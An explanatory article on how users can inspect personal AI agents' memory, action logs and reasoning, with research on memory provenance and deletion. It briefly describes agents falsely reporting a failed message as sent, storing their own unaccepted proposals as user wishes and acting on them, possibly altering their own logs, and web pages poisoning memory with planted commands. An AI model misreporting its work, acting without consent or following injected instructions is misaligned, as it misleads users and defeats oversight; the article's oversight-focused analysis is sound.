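# How users inspect the memory, action logs and reasoning of personal AI agents

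## Personal AI agents and the three records a user can open

A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for one person, with access to that person's files, accounts or devices. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "clear out my inbox" or "book a table", and the agent opens pages, reads documents, fills in forms and sends messages until it finishes or gets stuck. Much of this can happen while the user is asleep or at work. Afterwards, the user may be able to open three records: the agent's memory, which holds what it has stored about the user and past work; the log of the actions it took; and the reasoning text the underlying model wrote before it acted. Products differ in how much of each record they show, and some records are more reliable than others.

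A chatbot needs less checking than an agent because everything it produces is on the screen. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer with a bug to fix. A chatbot returns a patch, which the programmer reads before deciding whether to use it. An agent reads the code, edits the files, runs the tests and commits the result under the programmer's own credentials, with little review along the way. The paper calls each stretch of delegated work, from the user's instruction to the outcome the user reads, a run. An agent that misreads a request can open files the user never meant to expose, use up an allowance or permanently delete work, whereas a chatbot that misreads one gives a poor answer.

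There is no sharp line between chatbots and agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more it acts directly in the world, pursues long-term goals, and works with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. Some products now combine the two. Google's Gemini app has a switch between "Chat" and "Tasks", and Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* contrasts Tasks with standard chatbots, which wait for a prompt.

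### OpenClaw and Gemini

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. People talk to it through chat apps they already have, such as WhatsApp, Slack and iMessage. According to IBM's *OpenClaw*, its developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It came out in November 2025, and by August 2026 it had more than 370,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A second major version followed, with changes to memory, security and the browser interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). The language model can run outside the user's computer. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes the software sending each batch of text to a model provider the user has chosen.

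Google's agent runs mainly on Google's machines. The company launched it for paying subscribers in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, then renamed it Tasks in Gemini in November and made it free in six countries, as UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode* reports. ENTER.CO's *Gemini Tasks ya hace diligencias por ti, pero Colombia quedó por fuera* describes how Josh Woodward, a Google vice-president, asked the agent to get his vehicle serviced. Woodward said it phoned two dealers at once, waited on hold, matched a free slot to his calendar and booked it in under five minutes. This account comes from Google, which acknowledges in the same announcement that tasks can fail or stop halfway.

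An OpenClaw user can open the agent's memory files in any text editor, while a Gemini user gets a panel that Google designed. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, the panel lists the steps completed, under way and planned, and the files that the agent read or changed.

### What happens in a run

Suppose a user has a dental appointment on Tuesday afternoon and writes to their agent: "Move my dentist to later this week and let Sam know." Sam is the user's partner.

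A personal AI agent combines a language model, which reads and writes text, with a harness, which is ordinary software that stores files, carries out actions and records events. Chan and colleagues call much the same thing scaffolding. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the sequence its own harness follows, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a similar loop for agents built with Anthropic's tools.

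The harness receives the instruction first. In OpenClaw, it assigns the run an identifier and a timestamp, so its record begins before the model writes anything.

It then assembles the text the model will read. Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers measure price and speed in tokens. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. As freeCodeCamp explains, the model has no access to the user's history or its own tools unless the harness puts them in that window. OpenClaw keeps memory in plain text files and loads the main ones into the window at the start of a session, according to its *Memory overview*. For the dental errand, suppose the window now holds the instruction and three remembered facts: the user prefers morning appointments, Sam uses WhatsApp, and the user works from home on Thursdays.

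The model may begin its response with reasoning text that works out the next steps, such as finding the appointment in the calendar and then checking what the clinic has free on Thursday. Depending on the product, the user sees the raw text, a summary of it, or neither.

The model then makes a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as read a file, open a page or send a message. The request names the tool and gives the details in a fixed format. OpenClaw's harness checks those details against the tool's specification, carries out the call and emits two events that are used to build the action log, one when the call starts and another when it ends.

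A model can write out an action without the action taking place. For example, it sometimes prints a complete tool call as ordinary text in its reply, where the call has no effect. OpenClaw's harness can ask the model to correct this once. If the model prints the call as text again, the user sees a failure rather than a false report of success.

The result of each call is added to the context window and the model writes again, moving from the calendar to the clinic's booking page, back to the calendar, and then to WhatsApp. The loop normally ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as "Your dentist is now Thursday at 9:30, and I've told Sam." This message is the self-report, and it summarizes perhaps a dozen tool calls in two short clauses.

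A run can also create new memories. OpenClaw's standing instructions encourage the agent to record lasting facts as it works. Before condensing a long conversation, the harness also runs a silent extra turn that reminds the model to save important context. An agent asked only for a new appointment may therefore also save a new fact about the user.

### One errand in three records

After the dental run, the records might look like this.

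| Record | Who composes it | What it might contain | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Mostly the model | "Prefers morning appointments. Partner is Sam, on WhatsApp. Works from home on Thursdays." | What the agent takes to be true about me |
| Action log | The harness | Read calendar. Opened booking page. Submitted change from Tuesday 14:00 to Thursday 9:30; page returned "confirmed". Updated calendar. Sent WhatsApp message to Sam. | What it did |
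| Reasoning text | The model | "Thursday 9:30 is free. The user likes mornings and is at home that day, so this slot fits." | Why, by its own account, it did that |

If the user changed jobs in the spring and now commutes on Thursdays, the new appointment is inconvenient. The action log shows no errors because every call succeeded. The outdated line is in memory, and the user would learn from the reasoning text that it had apparently contributed to the decision.

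Or suppose the memory is correct, but the WhatsApp call failed and the agent still tells the user in its closing message that Sam knows. The reasoning text may contain a sensible plan to write to Sam. The user will find the failed call only in the log, not in the memory or the reasoning.

### Why the author of a record matters

The harness writes a log entry when it handles a call, so an entry for a message to Sam means that the harness processed a request to send one. The model writes the memory entries, reasoning text and self-reports, and what it writes can be false.

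The model that makes a mistake also writes the reasoning text, the message to Sam and the self-report. If it confuses this Thursday with the next, the same wrong date can appear in all three, and comparing them would only reassure the user. The log contains the date that the harness submitted to the clinic and whatever the clinic's page returned, so a user who compares it with their request has a real chance of noticing the error.

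Logs also have limits. OpenClaw trims tool results for size and processes image data before logging them, and an add-on can alter a result before the harness saves it to the transcript, the stored record of the conversation. The model also writes the details of each logged call, and these may be wrong. A log can show that the agent sent Sam a message and what it said, but not that the message was accurate. Similarly, a logged "confirmed" shows only that the clinic's page returned that word.

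The harness stores memory entries and feeds them back to the model, so a user who opens the files can see text that may steer later runs. The entries are less reliable as a description of the user. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes them as typically inferences that the agent has drawn about a person and stored in natural language. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that notices its user going to the pub after days full of meetings and starts reserving a table, although the user is trying to drink less. Entries also don't bind the agent, so one that reads "ask before messaging the clinic" is not a safeguard, though a user may take it for one. OpenClaw warns that memory does not enforce policy and directs users to its approval settings for that.

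Reasoning text needs similar care. A harness can save it word for word, but the text may not give the real reasons for the action. Products also do not always show reasoning separately from other records. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describes an activity view in OpenAI's agent that combines the model's reasoning with its actions, so users have to work out which lines record an event and which only discuss one.

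### What people want the records for

The obvious reason to open these records is to find mistakes. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* notes that a small error in one tool, such as a misread time zone, can carry through a chain of services, each of which handles only its own part of the task. If a dental appointment is an hour off in the calendar, the user will find out at the clinic if not before. But the only sign of an outdated medical record attached to a benefits application, another of New America's examples, might be an unexplained refusal.

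Privacy is another reason to inspect an agent's records. Google warns that its agent may share a user's name, contact details, files and preferences with websites during a task, and may itself choose which sites to visit. A user who wants to know where their details went needs a record of which sites the agent visited and what it entered there.

Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw, and coded each for something the writer valued and whether the agent had met it. Of the 18 parts of the system they distinguished, resource accounting, roughly the metering of what a run uses up, including money, had the lowest rate, with the value described as met in 35.3% of cases. A language model did the coding, and people who post about their agent on Reddit are not representative of all users, so the figure is better evidence of what bothers people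 than of how often metering fails.

Some actions can't be undone. Google designed its agent to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes data or makes a purchase. Even so, the company advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because they may run while the user is offline and unable to stop them. A record can't unsend the message to Sam, but a user who reads the record soon enough can still call the clinic.

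### Logs kept outside the agent

All of this assumes that somebody keeps a log where the agent's own account of events cannot replace it. Chan and colleagues made an early and detailed case for this. They wanted more of what they call visibility, which is information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They proposed three measures. Agent identifiers would let other parties know that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring would flag or block problem behaviour as it occurs. Activity logs would record certain inputs and outputs so that investigators could later trace a harm to its source.

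These logs would be kept by the deployer, the company that runs the agent and serves it to users, and by the provider of each tool or service the agent uses. The deployer can already see what goes into and out of the agent. Its log is better for understanding how the tools affected the agent's behaviour as a whole, while the provider's log may show more about what the tool itself caused. In the dental errand, the clinic is a provider, and its confirmation email is more useful to the user than the agent's closing message because neither the model nor the harness wrote it.

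Chan and colleagues wrote mainly for regulators and deployers, but they propose separate logs for the three records a user might open: tool use, internal reasoning and memory management. They remark that the memory log could help a user trying to understand the agent. A fuller log is more useful, but it costs more to store, takes more expertise to read and exposes more of the user's life. The log of one dental errand contains a medical appointment, a partner's contact details and part of a calendar. For that reason, they want the amount of logging to depend on the risk, and they do not call for immediate adoption. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes up their argument, finds that visibility remains limited and urges developers and regulators to make it a priority.

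An agent like OpenClaw does not fit the scheme well. Chan and colleagues foresaw that people would run agents on their own hardware, without a deployer. The user then holds the log, which is good for privacy. But the log may be on a computer the agent can access, and an agent with wide enough permissions could in principle alter or delete it. The agent could not alter the records kept by the clinic, the messaging service or, where the model runs remotely, the company that supplies the model, if that company keeps logs.

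## How agents store memories and show them to users

The agent picks out something worth keeping and writes it down as a memory entry. Later it may merge the entry with others or shorten it. The entry has no effect until the harness selects it and inserts it into the model's context window. The version the user sees, in a file or on a settings page, may not match what the model receives.

The dental errand depended on a stored memory that the user works from home on Thursdays. OpenClaw would keep that fact in a plain text file, ChatGPT might keep it as an entry in a list, and Gemini and Claude would show it in an overview written by the model.

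### Plain files in OpenClaw

OpenClaw stores its memory in four kinds of file. `USER.md` holds preferences and facts about the person, and `MEMORY.md` holds other lasting facts and decisions. The agent writes running observations in a daily note, a file named by date. `DREAMS.md` is a diary of changes to memory for the user to read.

Suppose the user mentions, while arranging a parcel delivery, that they're at home on Thursdays. If they add "remember that", the agent writes it to the appropriate file. The agent may also put it in the daily note without being asked. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent extra turn in which the model can save the remark, but only by adding new text to the daily note. OpenClaw can also read the transcript after the session ends and extract possible memories from it.

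OpenClaw holds most new entries until 3 a.m., when a scheduled job called dreaming decides which to promote to `MEMORY.md`, its long-term memory. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* lists the weights used to score each entry: 0.30 for relevance (how well it has matched past searches), 0.24 for how often it has come up, 0.15 for recency, 0.15 for the variety of queries that retrieved it, 0.10 for recurrence over several days, and 0.06 for the density of concepts in the text. An entry must also reach minimum values for its score, number of recalls and number of distinct queries. Entries that keep turning out to be useful will therefore reach long-term memory. This filters out a lot of noise, but it doesn't test whether an entry is true, so an outdated fact that the agent looks up every week will score well.

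A language model then compares the remaining candidates with the current `MEMORY.md` and chooses what to add, what to merge and which old entries to remove. The model returns only these choices, and ordinary code builds the new file from the stored text of each candidate. The code also adds a reference to the lines each candidate came from and, by default, rejects any rewrite that would lose more than a quarter of the existing entries. OpenClaw saves the previous version in a database and writes the number of changes and some highlights to `DREAMS.md`, which gives users a place to check if a line disappears overnight.

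Entries in `USER.md` are written as commands, using words such as "Always" or "Prefer". OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* cites benchmark results in which models stopped applying a preference after a few turns if it was only present in the context, and did better when the relevant instruction was repeated near the question. For example, "I'm at home on Thursdays" might be stored as "Prefer Thursday mornings for appointments". The model can follow the command more easily, but a user who rereads it after changing jobs won't see the original statement about being at home on Thursdays, which is no longer true.

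### What OpenClaw inserts into the context window

A memory file on disk can contain text that the model doesn't read. If `MEMORY.md` exceeds its size limit, OpenClaw gives the model a truncated copy and leaves the full file on disk. OpenClaw's *Context* gives default limits of 20,000 characters for a single file and 60,000 in total for the files that OpenClaw loads automatically.

OpenClaw may also leave a file out altogether. It labels each piece of indexed memory with one of four origins: the owner typed it, the agent derived it from what the owner typed, it came from outside, or it is a system instruction. Material from outside includes web pages and messages from other people in a group chat. The labels are stored in a database, so the model can't change them by writing a sentence that claims to come from the owner. If OpenClaw's records mark `MEMORY.md` as untrusted, OpenClaw stops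 loading the file automatically, though the agent can still search it. The file looks no different in a text editor. A diagnostic command, `openclaw doctor`, lists the excluded files with the time and session of each file's last recorded write, which may be later than the write that caused the exclusion.

This caution is meant to stop an attacker from using memory to make one instruction last. A web page might tell the agent to note a harmful command as important, and if the agent saved it as a trusted memory, the command would come back in later sessions. Once a tool returns text from the web, OpenClaw therefore treats everything the model writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted. By OpenClaw's own account, reading a local file does not trigger the same treatment, so notes that the agent makes from a downloaded document can keep a trusted label.

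In OpenClaw, the command `/context list` shows the size of each loaded file on disk and the size of the portion inserted into the model's context. In OpenClaw's sample output, all 388 characters of `USER.md` are inserted. The command doesn't show the text itself, so users can tell that OpenClaw cut a file but not which lines it left out.

OpenClaw loads some memories later in the conversation. An entry in `MEMORY.md` or `USER.md` can have trigger phrases, and when a message matches them strongly enough, OpenClaw inserts up to three matching entries in a block that the user doesn't see. The agent can also search older notes. The search multiplies relevance by importance and by a factor that halves every 30 days, so a two-month-old note must be four times as relevant as an equally important new one to rank the same.

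OpenClaw describes the whole system as having "no hidden state", which is roughly right for remembered facts. It is less accurate for standing intentions, such as "when the release comes up, mention the changelog", because OpenClaw keeps these in a database table instead of a text file. The agent can list them with a tool, but a user who only reads the files won't find them. OpenClaw's documentation is also inconsistent about when daily notes load. According to its memory overview, today's and yesterday's notes load when the user starts or resets a session, but according to *Memory architecture*, they load only when the agent recalls them.

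### Deleting a memory from OpenClaw

If the user deletes the line about Thursdays in a text editor, OpenClaw stops loading it at the start of each session. The daily note where the agent first wrote the line and the transcript of the conversation about the parcel both remain, and the agent may still find the note by searching.

A separate command, `openclaw memory forget`, lets the user select whole sessions to forget, but not individual facts, according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*. The command removes the entries that OpenClaw has traced to those sessions, even if an entry also drew on other conversations. It also records the sessions as forgotten so that the nightly job doesn't learn from them again. It runs immediately without asking for confirmation, although the user can request a preview first.

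Forgetting a session still leaves the original transcripts, many freeform edits, paraphrases that OpenClaw can't trace, backups and the memories of any other agents. Deleting the session is a separate operation, and even then OpenClaw ordinarily keeps an archive of the transcript. OpenClaw says that an empty preview is "not a certificate that no related information remains", and that its records of forgotten sessions don't prove that the data has been physically removed from storage.

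### Hermes and OpenJarvis

Hermes, an agent whose code is on GitHub, also keeps a `MEMORY.md` and a `USER.md`. According to the description of *dream*, a tool that tidies agents' memory files, Hermes's limit is 2,200 characters, about a ninth of OpenClaw's default for one file. A person can read that much in a couple of minutes. OpenClaw can import both Hermes files and keeps the copies in a separate folder, where the agent can search them without loading them into every session.

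A short, readable file can still mislead the person it describes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents remember the difference between what the user agreed to and what the agent only suggested. In the main example, an agent offers to decline all future cold sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and moves on without answering in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it without asking if the user accepted the offer, but not if the user never answered.

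They wrote 160 scenarios of this kind, each with five variants: the user accepted the assistant's proposal, ignored it, revised it, or limited its scope, or the assistant never made it. They placed each test in a history of 18 sessions spread over several months. Their main measure, sensitivity, is the share of matched pairs in which the agent acts on the accepted proposal and asks about the ignored one. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

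With a Qwen model, Hermes scored 0.21 and OpenJarvis, an agent for personal devices, scored 0.13. Turning memory on made Hermes 14 percentage points more likely to carry out proposals the user had ignored, and OpenJarvis 11 points more likely. This may be because, across two models, when the agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. A user who opened such an agent's memory could find the agent's own idea recorded as if the user had asked for it.

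Chen and colleagues used synthetic conversations and simulated the agents' actions. They divided proposals into accepted and ignored, but real agreement is often vaguer, so these categories cover only some of the responses an agent will get. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they found that users implicitly accepted 41.3% of assistants' proposals and did not respond at all to 24.3%. The vaguer the agreement, the more a user needs to see that a memory entry began as a suggestion.

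The proposed remedy is a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and the supporting dialogue. A check then consults the ledger before consequential actions. In tests with LangMem, a memory system that extracts and consolidates memories from conversations, the rate of unauthorized actions fell from 0.44 to 0.08 with the Qwen model and from 0.30 to 0.09 with a DeepSeek model. Sensitivity rose too, but only to 0.51 and 0.36 respectively, so the agents still got one or both cases wrong in many pairs.

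### ChatGPT's saved memories

ChatGPT's saved memories are separate entries that the user can read and delete one at a time. If ChatGPT had saved the fact about Thursdays, the user would find it in the memory settings. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*.

This list no longer covers everything ChatGPT can remember. A second setting, "Reference chat history", lets it use relevant information from past conversations in new ones. OpenAI says these details can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful, and recommends saved memories for anything the user wants it to keep. Through this setting, the remark about Thursdays could affect a suggested appointment without ever appearing in the list.

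OpenAI has also added a generated memory summary alongside ChatGPT's list of memories. The user can correct the summary or mark a subject with "Don't mention this again". According to AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory* (2026), a vendor's guide that cites OpenAI's help pages, the summary may omit details or sources that ChatGPT can use. A personalized reply may show its sources underneath, which can help the user notice when a memory has affected it. The controls vary with the user's plan, region and platform.

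Much of the selection now happens in the background. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a process, also called dreaming, that picks out useful information from past chats. By OpenAI's own figures, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Users still can't assume that ChatGPT will apply a stored preference in every reply.

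Deleting memories has become more complicated as their sources have multiplied. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a fact, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps for the same information. Changes may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

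Turning off saved memory in ChatGPT doesn't delete memories it has already stored. OpenAI promised in its original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that temporary chats would not use memory. By September 2026, according to AI Toolbox, a temporary chat could use existing memories unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message.

### Overviews in Gemini and Claude

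Gemini shows users a description of themselves called the Memory summary. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that Gemini generates the summary when the user opens it and sorts the information into categories such as personal data, career and interests. Users can rewrite or delete any line themselves, or type an instruction for Gemini to make the change. A memory history records what changed and when. The feature is available in the United States to paid subscribers who have memory switched on.

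With that history, a user who corrected the fact about Thursdays in the spring can check whether the correction went through and whether the entry has changed since. An ordinary text file doesn't keep this history unless the user or the software saves old versions.

A memory summary can present a passing interest as a lasting trait. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reviewer found that Gemini had confused some of his actual interests with experiments he had run on the chatbot. He could correct the error by telling Gemini about it, and he reports that Gemini asks a follow-up question if a request is unclear. But he had to notice the error first, which is easier with a hobby than with, for example, the date of an old address.

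Removing a line from Gemini's summary does not delete the original conversation, according to TechRadar, which cites Google's privacy documentation. The user has to delete the chat separately in the activity settings, and Gemini then stops using it for personalization. Turning memory off stops Gemini from adding new facts but does not delete the old ones. According to Engadget, a separate setting called "Keep Activity" controls whether Google saves chats, and when it is off, they disappear after 72 hours.

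Claude divides its memory into topics. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that the user can delete a topic, or open it and describe what should change. The user doesn't edit the text directly, so it's worth rereading the topic afterwards. Ordinary chats and Cowork sessions share this memory. Each project has a separate memory with a daily summary that the user can edit, so someone with several projects has several memories to check.

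Anthropic also limits what Claude saves to memory. By default, Claude doesn't save memories about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity, so it could presumably remember that the user works from home on Thursdays but not the reason for the dental appointment. If the user allows these memories, Claude displays a notice each time it creates one. It never saves certain details, such as government ID numbers. The OpenClaw project is less strict at this stage and acknowledges that the software does not mask secrets in transcripts before the nightly job reads them.

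Users can delete a single topic from Claude's memory, permanently erase all of it by resetting, or pause memory if they may want it back. Engadget describes these as controls over memory, not as ways to delete past chats.

| Design | What the user sees | What the user can edit | What stays after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files (OpenClaw) | The stored text | Any line, in a text editor | Transcripts, and often daily notes, paraphrases and backups |
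| List of entries (ChatGPT) | Saved memories, plus a summary that may omit details | Saved memories and the summary | The original chat, and copies in files or connected apps; possibly logs for up to 30 days |
| Generated overview (Gemini, Claude) | Gemini: a summary and its history. Claude: topics | Gemini: any line. Claude: any topic, by describing the change | Gemini: the original conversation |

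How much these pages omit, and whether people open them, is the subject of the next section.

### Tracing a memory to its source

Provenance is the link from a stored memory to its source. A user who finds "Works from home on Thursdays" and can't remember mentioning it would want to see the conversation it came from and the date. The date alone might show that the entry was made before the user changed jobs.

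Many agents get their memory from specialist services such as Zep and Mem0, which differ in how they record provenance. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) compares four services and ranks Zep's provenance records as the strongest. Zep stores facts as a network of people, things and the relations between them, and links each fact to an identifier for the episode it came from. It also records when each fact was true, so it could in principle store "works from home on Thursdays" as true until the spring. Mem0 mainly keeps timestamps of when information entered the system. Supermemory returns passages of the source text along with the memory, and Letta keeps a history of how the agent edited its own memory.

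OpenClaw can trace a memory entry back to the transcripts it came from if its automatic process created the entry. Code maintains these links when the nightly job merges two entries, so the model can't invent them. OpenClaw warns that handwritten notes and direct edits by the agent may have no such link. When OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT, it said that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". ChatGPT has partly changed this by showing sources under some replies.

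Gulaya argues that finding the source of a fact isn't enough, because an agent may also hold beliefs about how a person thinks, such as "puts family ahead of convenience", that no single sentence in a chat will confirm or refute. He wants users to be able to trace an agent's output to the general belief behind it, then to the facts that support the belief, and then to the source passage for each fact. If the user corrects a fact, the belief based on it should change too.

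He has a stake in this because he builds Base Layer, a system that produces such descriptions. He took the autobiographies of 14 historical figures, wrote a description of each person from the first half of the book, and asked a model to predict how they would respond to situations in the second half. Other models graded the answers from 1 to 5. For the nine people the model knew least about, a description of roughly 7,000 tokens (about 5,000 words) raised the score by 0.68 points, compared with 0.91 for the whole first half of the book. The description tended to lower scores on questions that only required looking up a fact. The result is encouraging for inspection because an ordinary user might read 5,000 words about themselves but would never reread years of chats. We don't yet know whether it holds for living people whose records consist of errands and half-finished conversations.

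Gulaya gave several memory systems the same pool of facts and had each retrieve the ten most relevant to a question. On average, the selections of any two systems overlapped by 8.3%, and in 35.9% of comparisons they had no fact in common. A user who reads every stored entry therefore learns little about which ones the agent will use for a given request.

OpenClaw's four provenance labels record where a statement came from, but not whether the user agreed to it. Models also don't reliably use the evidence they have. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full conversation history, 71% of the errors occurred even though the relevant exchange was available. Telling the model whether the user had accepted a proposal helped much more. With reasoning switched on, a DeepSeek model's sensitivity was 0.07 when it saw only the proposals and 0.73 when it also saw their status. A source link helps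 a person check an entry, but recording whether the user accepted the proposal seems to be a better way to guide the agent's behaviour.

### Should the law require a memory page?

Companies currently decide for themselves how much of an agent's memory to show users. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose regulating what agents show users and what they let users control. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that a rule could cover, including memory that users can inspect, change, add to and delete.

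Feng and colleagues draw on existing law to argue for rules on user controls. Several jurisdictions require marketing emails to have a one-click unsubscribe button, and European and Californian privacy rules require companies to present choices about personal data. Requiring a button also affects the software behind it, because a "delete" control only works if the software can find and delete the entry. Feng and colleagues accept that developers already have commercial reasons to build such features, but they want rules so that a company can't remove one because it is inconvenient or because a version without it did better in a test.

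They worry in particular about companies burying the memory page deep in a settings menu, and suggest regulating the number of clicks needed to reach it. Gemini would do reasonably well by that measure, since web users need three clicks to open the summary and a fourth to edit it. But a limit on clicks wouldn't help anyone who is outside the United States or doesn't have a paid plan, because they can't open the summary at all.

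Feng and colleagues' own priorities also count against requiring memory pages first. They recommend that regulators begin with features that companies have little incentive to provide, such as a display showing whether the sealed-off environment in which an agent runs is still secure. Memory pages are spreading without a legal requirement. The stronger reason for a rule may be the quality of the page, since a company could comply with a requirement to provide one by putting an incomplete summary one click away. Feng and colleagues want independent evaluators to verify that required features behave as expected. For memory, this would mean comparing the page with the store behind it and with what the harness inserts into the context window. They also call for tests of how such rules affect users in practice, in case the rules backfire.

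Users of self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw already have the memory files and don't need a company to give them access. For many people, the obstacle would be having to use a text editor and the command line. A rule based on the number of clicks in a settings menu would do little to address that.

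## What the memory page leaves out, and how people use it

A memory page shows what an agent's memory contains when the user opens the page. To find out what is missing, researchers have to compare the page with another record, such as the conversations the entries came from or a log of everything the software wrote to memory. Two teams did this in 2026, one with ChatGPT and the other with a small companion agent. People mostly talked to these systems instead of giving them tasks, but both write and store memories much as a personal agent does.

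### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 users. The team recruited them through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and they requested their chat histories and donated them. European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe.

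The donated files record each time ChatGPT used "bio", the internal tool that saves, changes and deletes memories. Dash and colleagues traced each update to the text the model sent to the tool and to the user's preceding message. They found entries for 65 of the 80 users, an average of about 32 each. The files don't cover what ChatGPT draws from past chats through its separate chat-history setting.

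The team searched users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save", "add to memory" and "forget", and found requests for only 84 of the 2,050 entries, or 4%. It attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT's own initiative. The search probably missed some requests. Someone who writes "from now on, call me Ana" is in effect asking ChatGPT to remember a name without using any of those terms. The terms given in the paper are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed three requests for every one it found, about 84% of the entries would still be unrequested. People who have never asked ChatGPT to remember anything may not think to check what it has saved.

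OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, but the company says it trained the model not to do this with sensitive information. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, the model the users had talked to, label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, such as names, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. That 7% is about 143 entries, so even if all 84 requested entries had been sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 other sensitive entries without a detected request. Among users, 54% had at least one entry in a protected category, and 35% had one about their health. The labels are approximate. In a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' 74% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

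GPT-4o also classified 52% of entries as describing the user's state of mind. One recorded a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Most of these entries were milder, with 73% containing a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals.

On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history. In the paper's abstract, this becomes the slightly different claim that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. An entry can share every word with the history and still be false. For example, a user who writes "my sister works from home on Thursdays" has supplied every word of the false entry "works from home on Thursdays". The history also included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so one mistaken entry could count as support for the next. When the researchers compared entries only with the message that had triggered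 them, the overlap fell to 47%.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some low-rated entries were probably correct, because they came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. On these figures, a user with 32 entries would have about three with little or no support among many accurate ones.

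### How Lita lost most of its observations

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion agent they built at a Japanese consultancy. Lita talked with nine of their colleagues on Slack for about a month and sometimes started conversations itself. The audit compared what Lita said about itself with what its users believed and with what the software had logged.

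Lita's long-term memory had three layers: facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself had changed. Ikeda and Ishikawa designed the second and third layers so that repeated observations would reinforce each other. Every new entry started with a confidence score of 0.3. If it matched an existing entry, the software would add 0.1 to the older entry's score instead of storing a duplicate. When a store was full, the software would remove the entry with the lowest score, so over time Lita would keep whatever it had observed most often.

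To test whether two entries matched, the software split each one at its spaces and looked for at least three pieces in common. This works reasonably well in English. "User works from home on Thursdays" and "User was home on Thursdays" share "user", "home", "on" and "Thursdays", so the software would merge them. But Lita's entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The software therefore treated each entry as a single piece, so no two entries could share three, even if they were identical. The researchers checked all 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 entries left in Lita's account of itself and found no shared pieces.

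As a result, no entry in either layer rose above 0.3. Lita kept 106 of the 402 observations it wrote about its users, discarding 73.6%, and 50 of the 184 entries it wrote about itself. The layer of simple facts worked properly and kept all 253 entries.

Since every entry had the same score, the software removed the oldest one each time a store filled up. Only 12 of 61 observations remained for Lita's heaviest user, compared with 10 of 15 for the lightest. Some loss was inevitable because each person's store held only 12 observations. But with a working test, repeated observations would have strengthened one another, and the software would have chosen which to keep based on evidence rather than age.

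Lita's users could type a command to list what it remembered and had inferred about them. The heaviest user would have seen a dozen observations, with no sign that Lita had discarded 49 others. That user could have noticed the loss only with an older copy of the list, and could have found the fault only if they also knew which entries the software should have merged.

Even the people who built Lita missed the fault. Ikeda exported the whole store of self-descriptions in April to prepare a questionnaire, and again three days later. The audit revealed the fault four months after that. According to the paper, thirty lines of the write logs were enough to show it.

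The nine users gave Lita an average of 66.7% of the rating scale for remembering what they had talked about. That rating was fair, because the layer that stored facts had worked. They gave it 50% for understanding their interests, although it had lost most of its observations about them. Only one agreed that Lita seemed to change through its conversations. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can judge claims about an agent's behaviour or about themselves, but not about how the agent works internally. They think that when an agent recalls one thing correctly, people also give it credit for processes they can't see.

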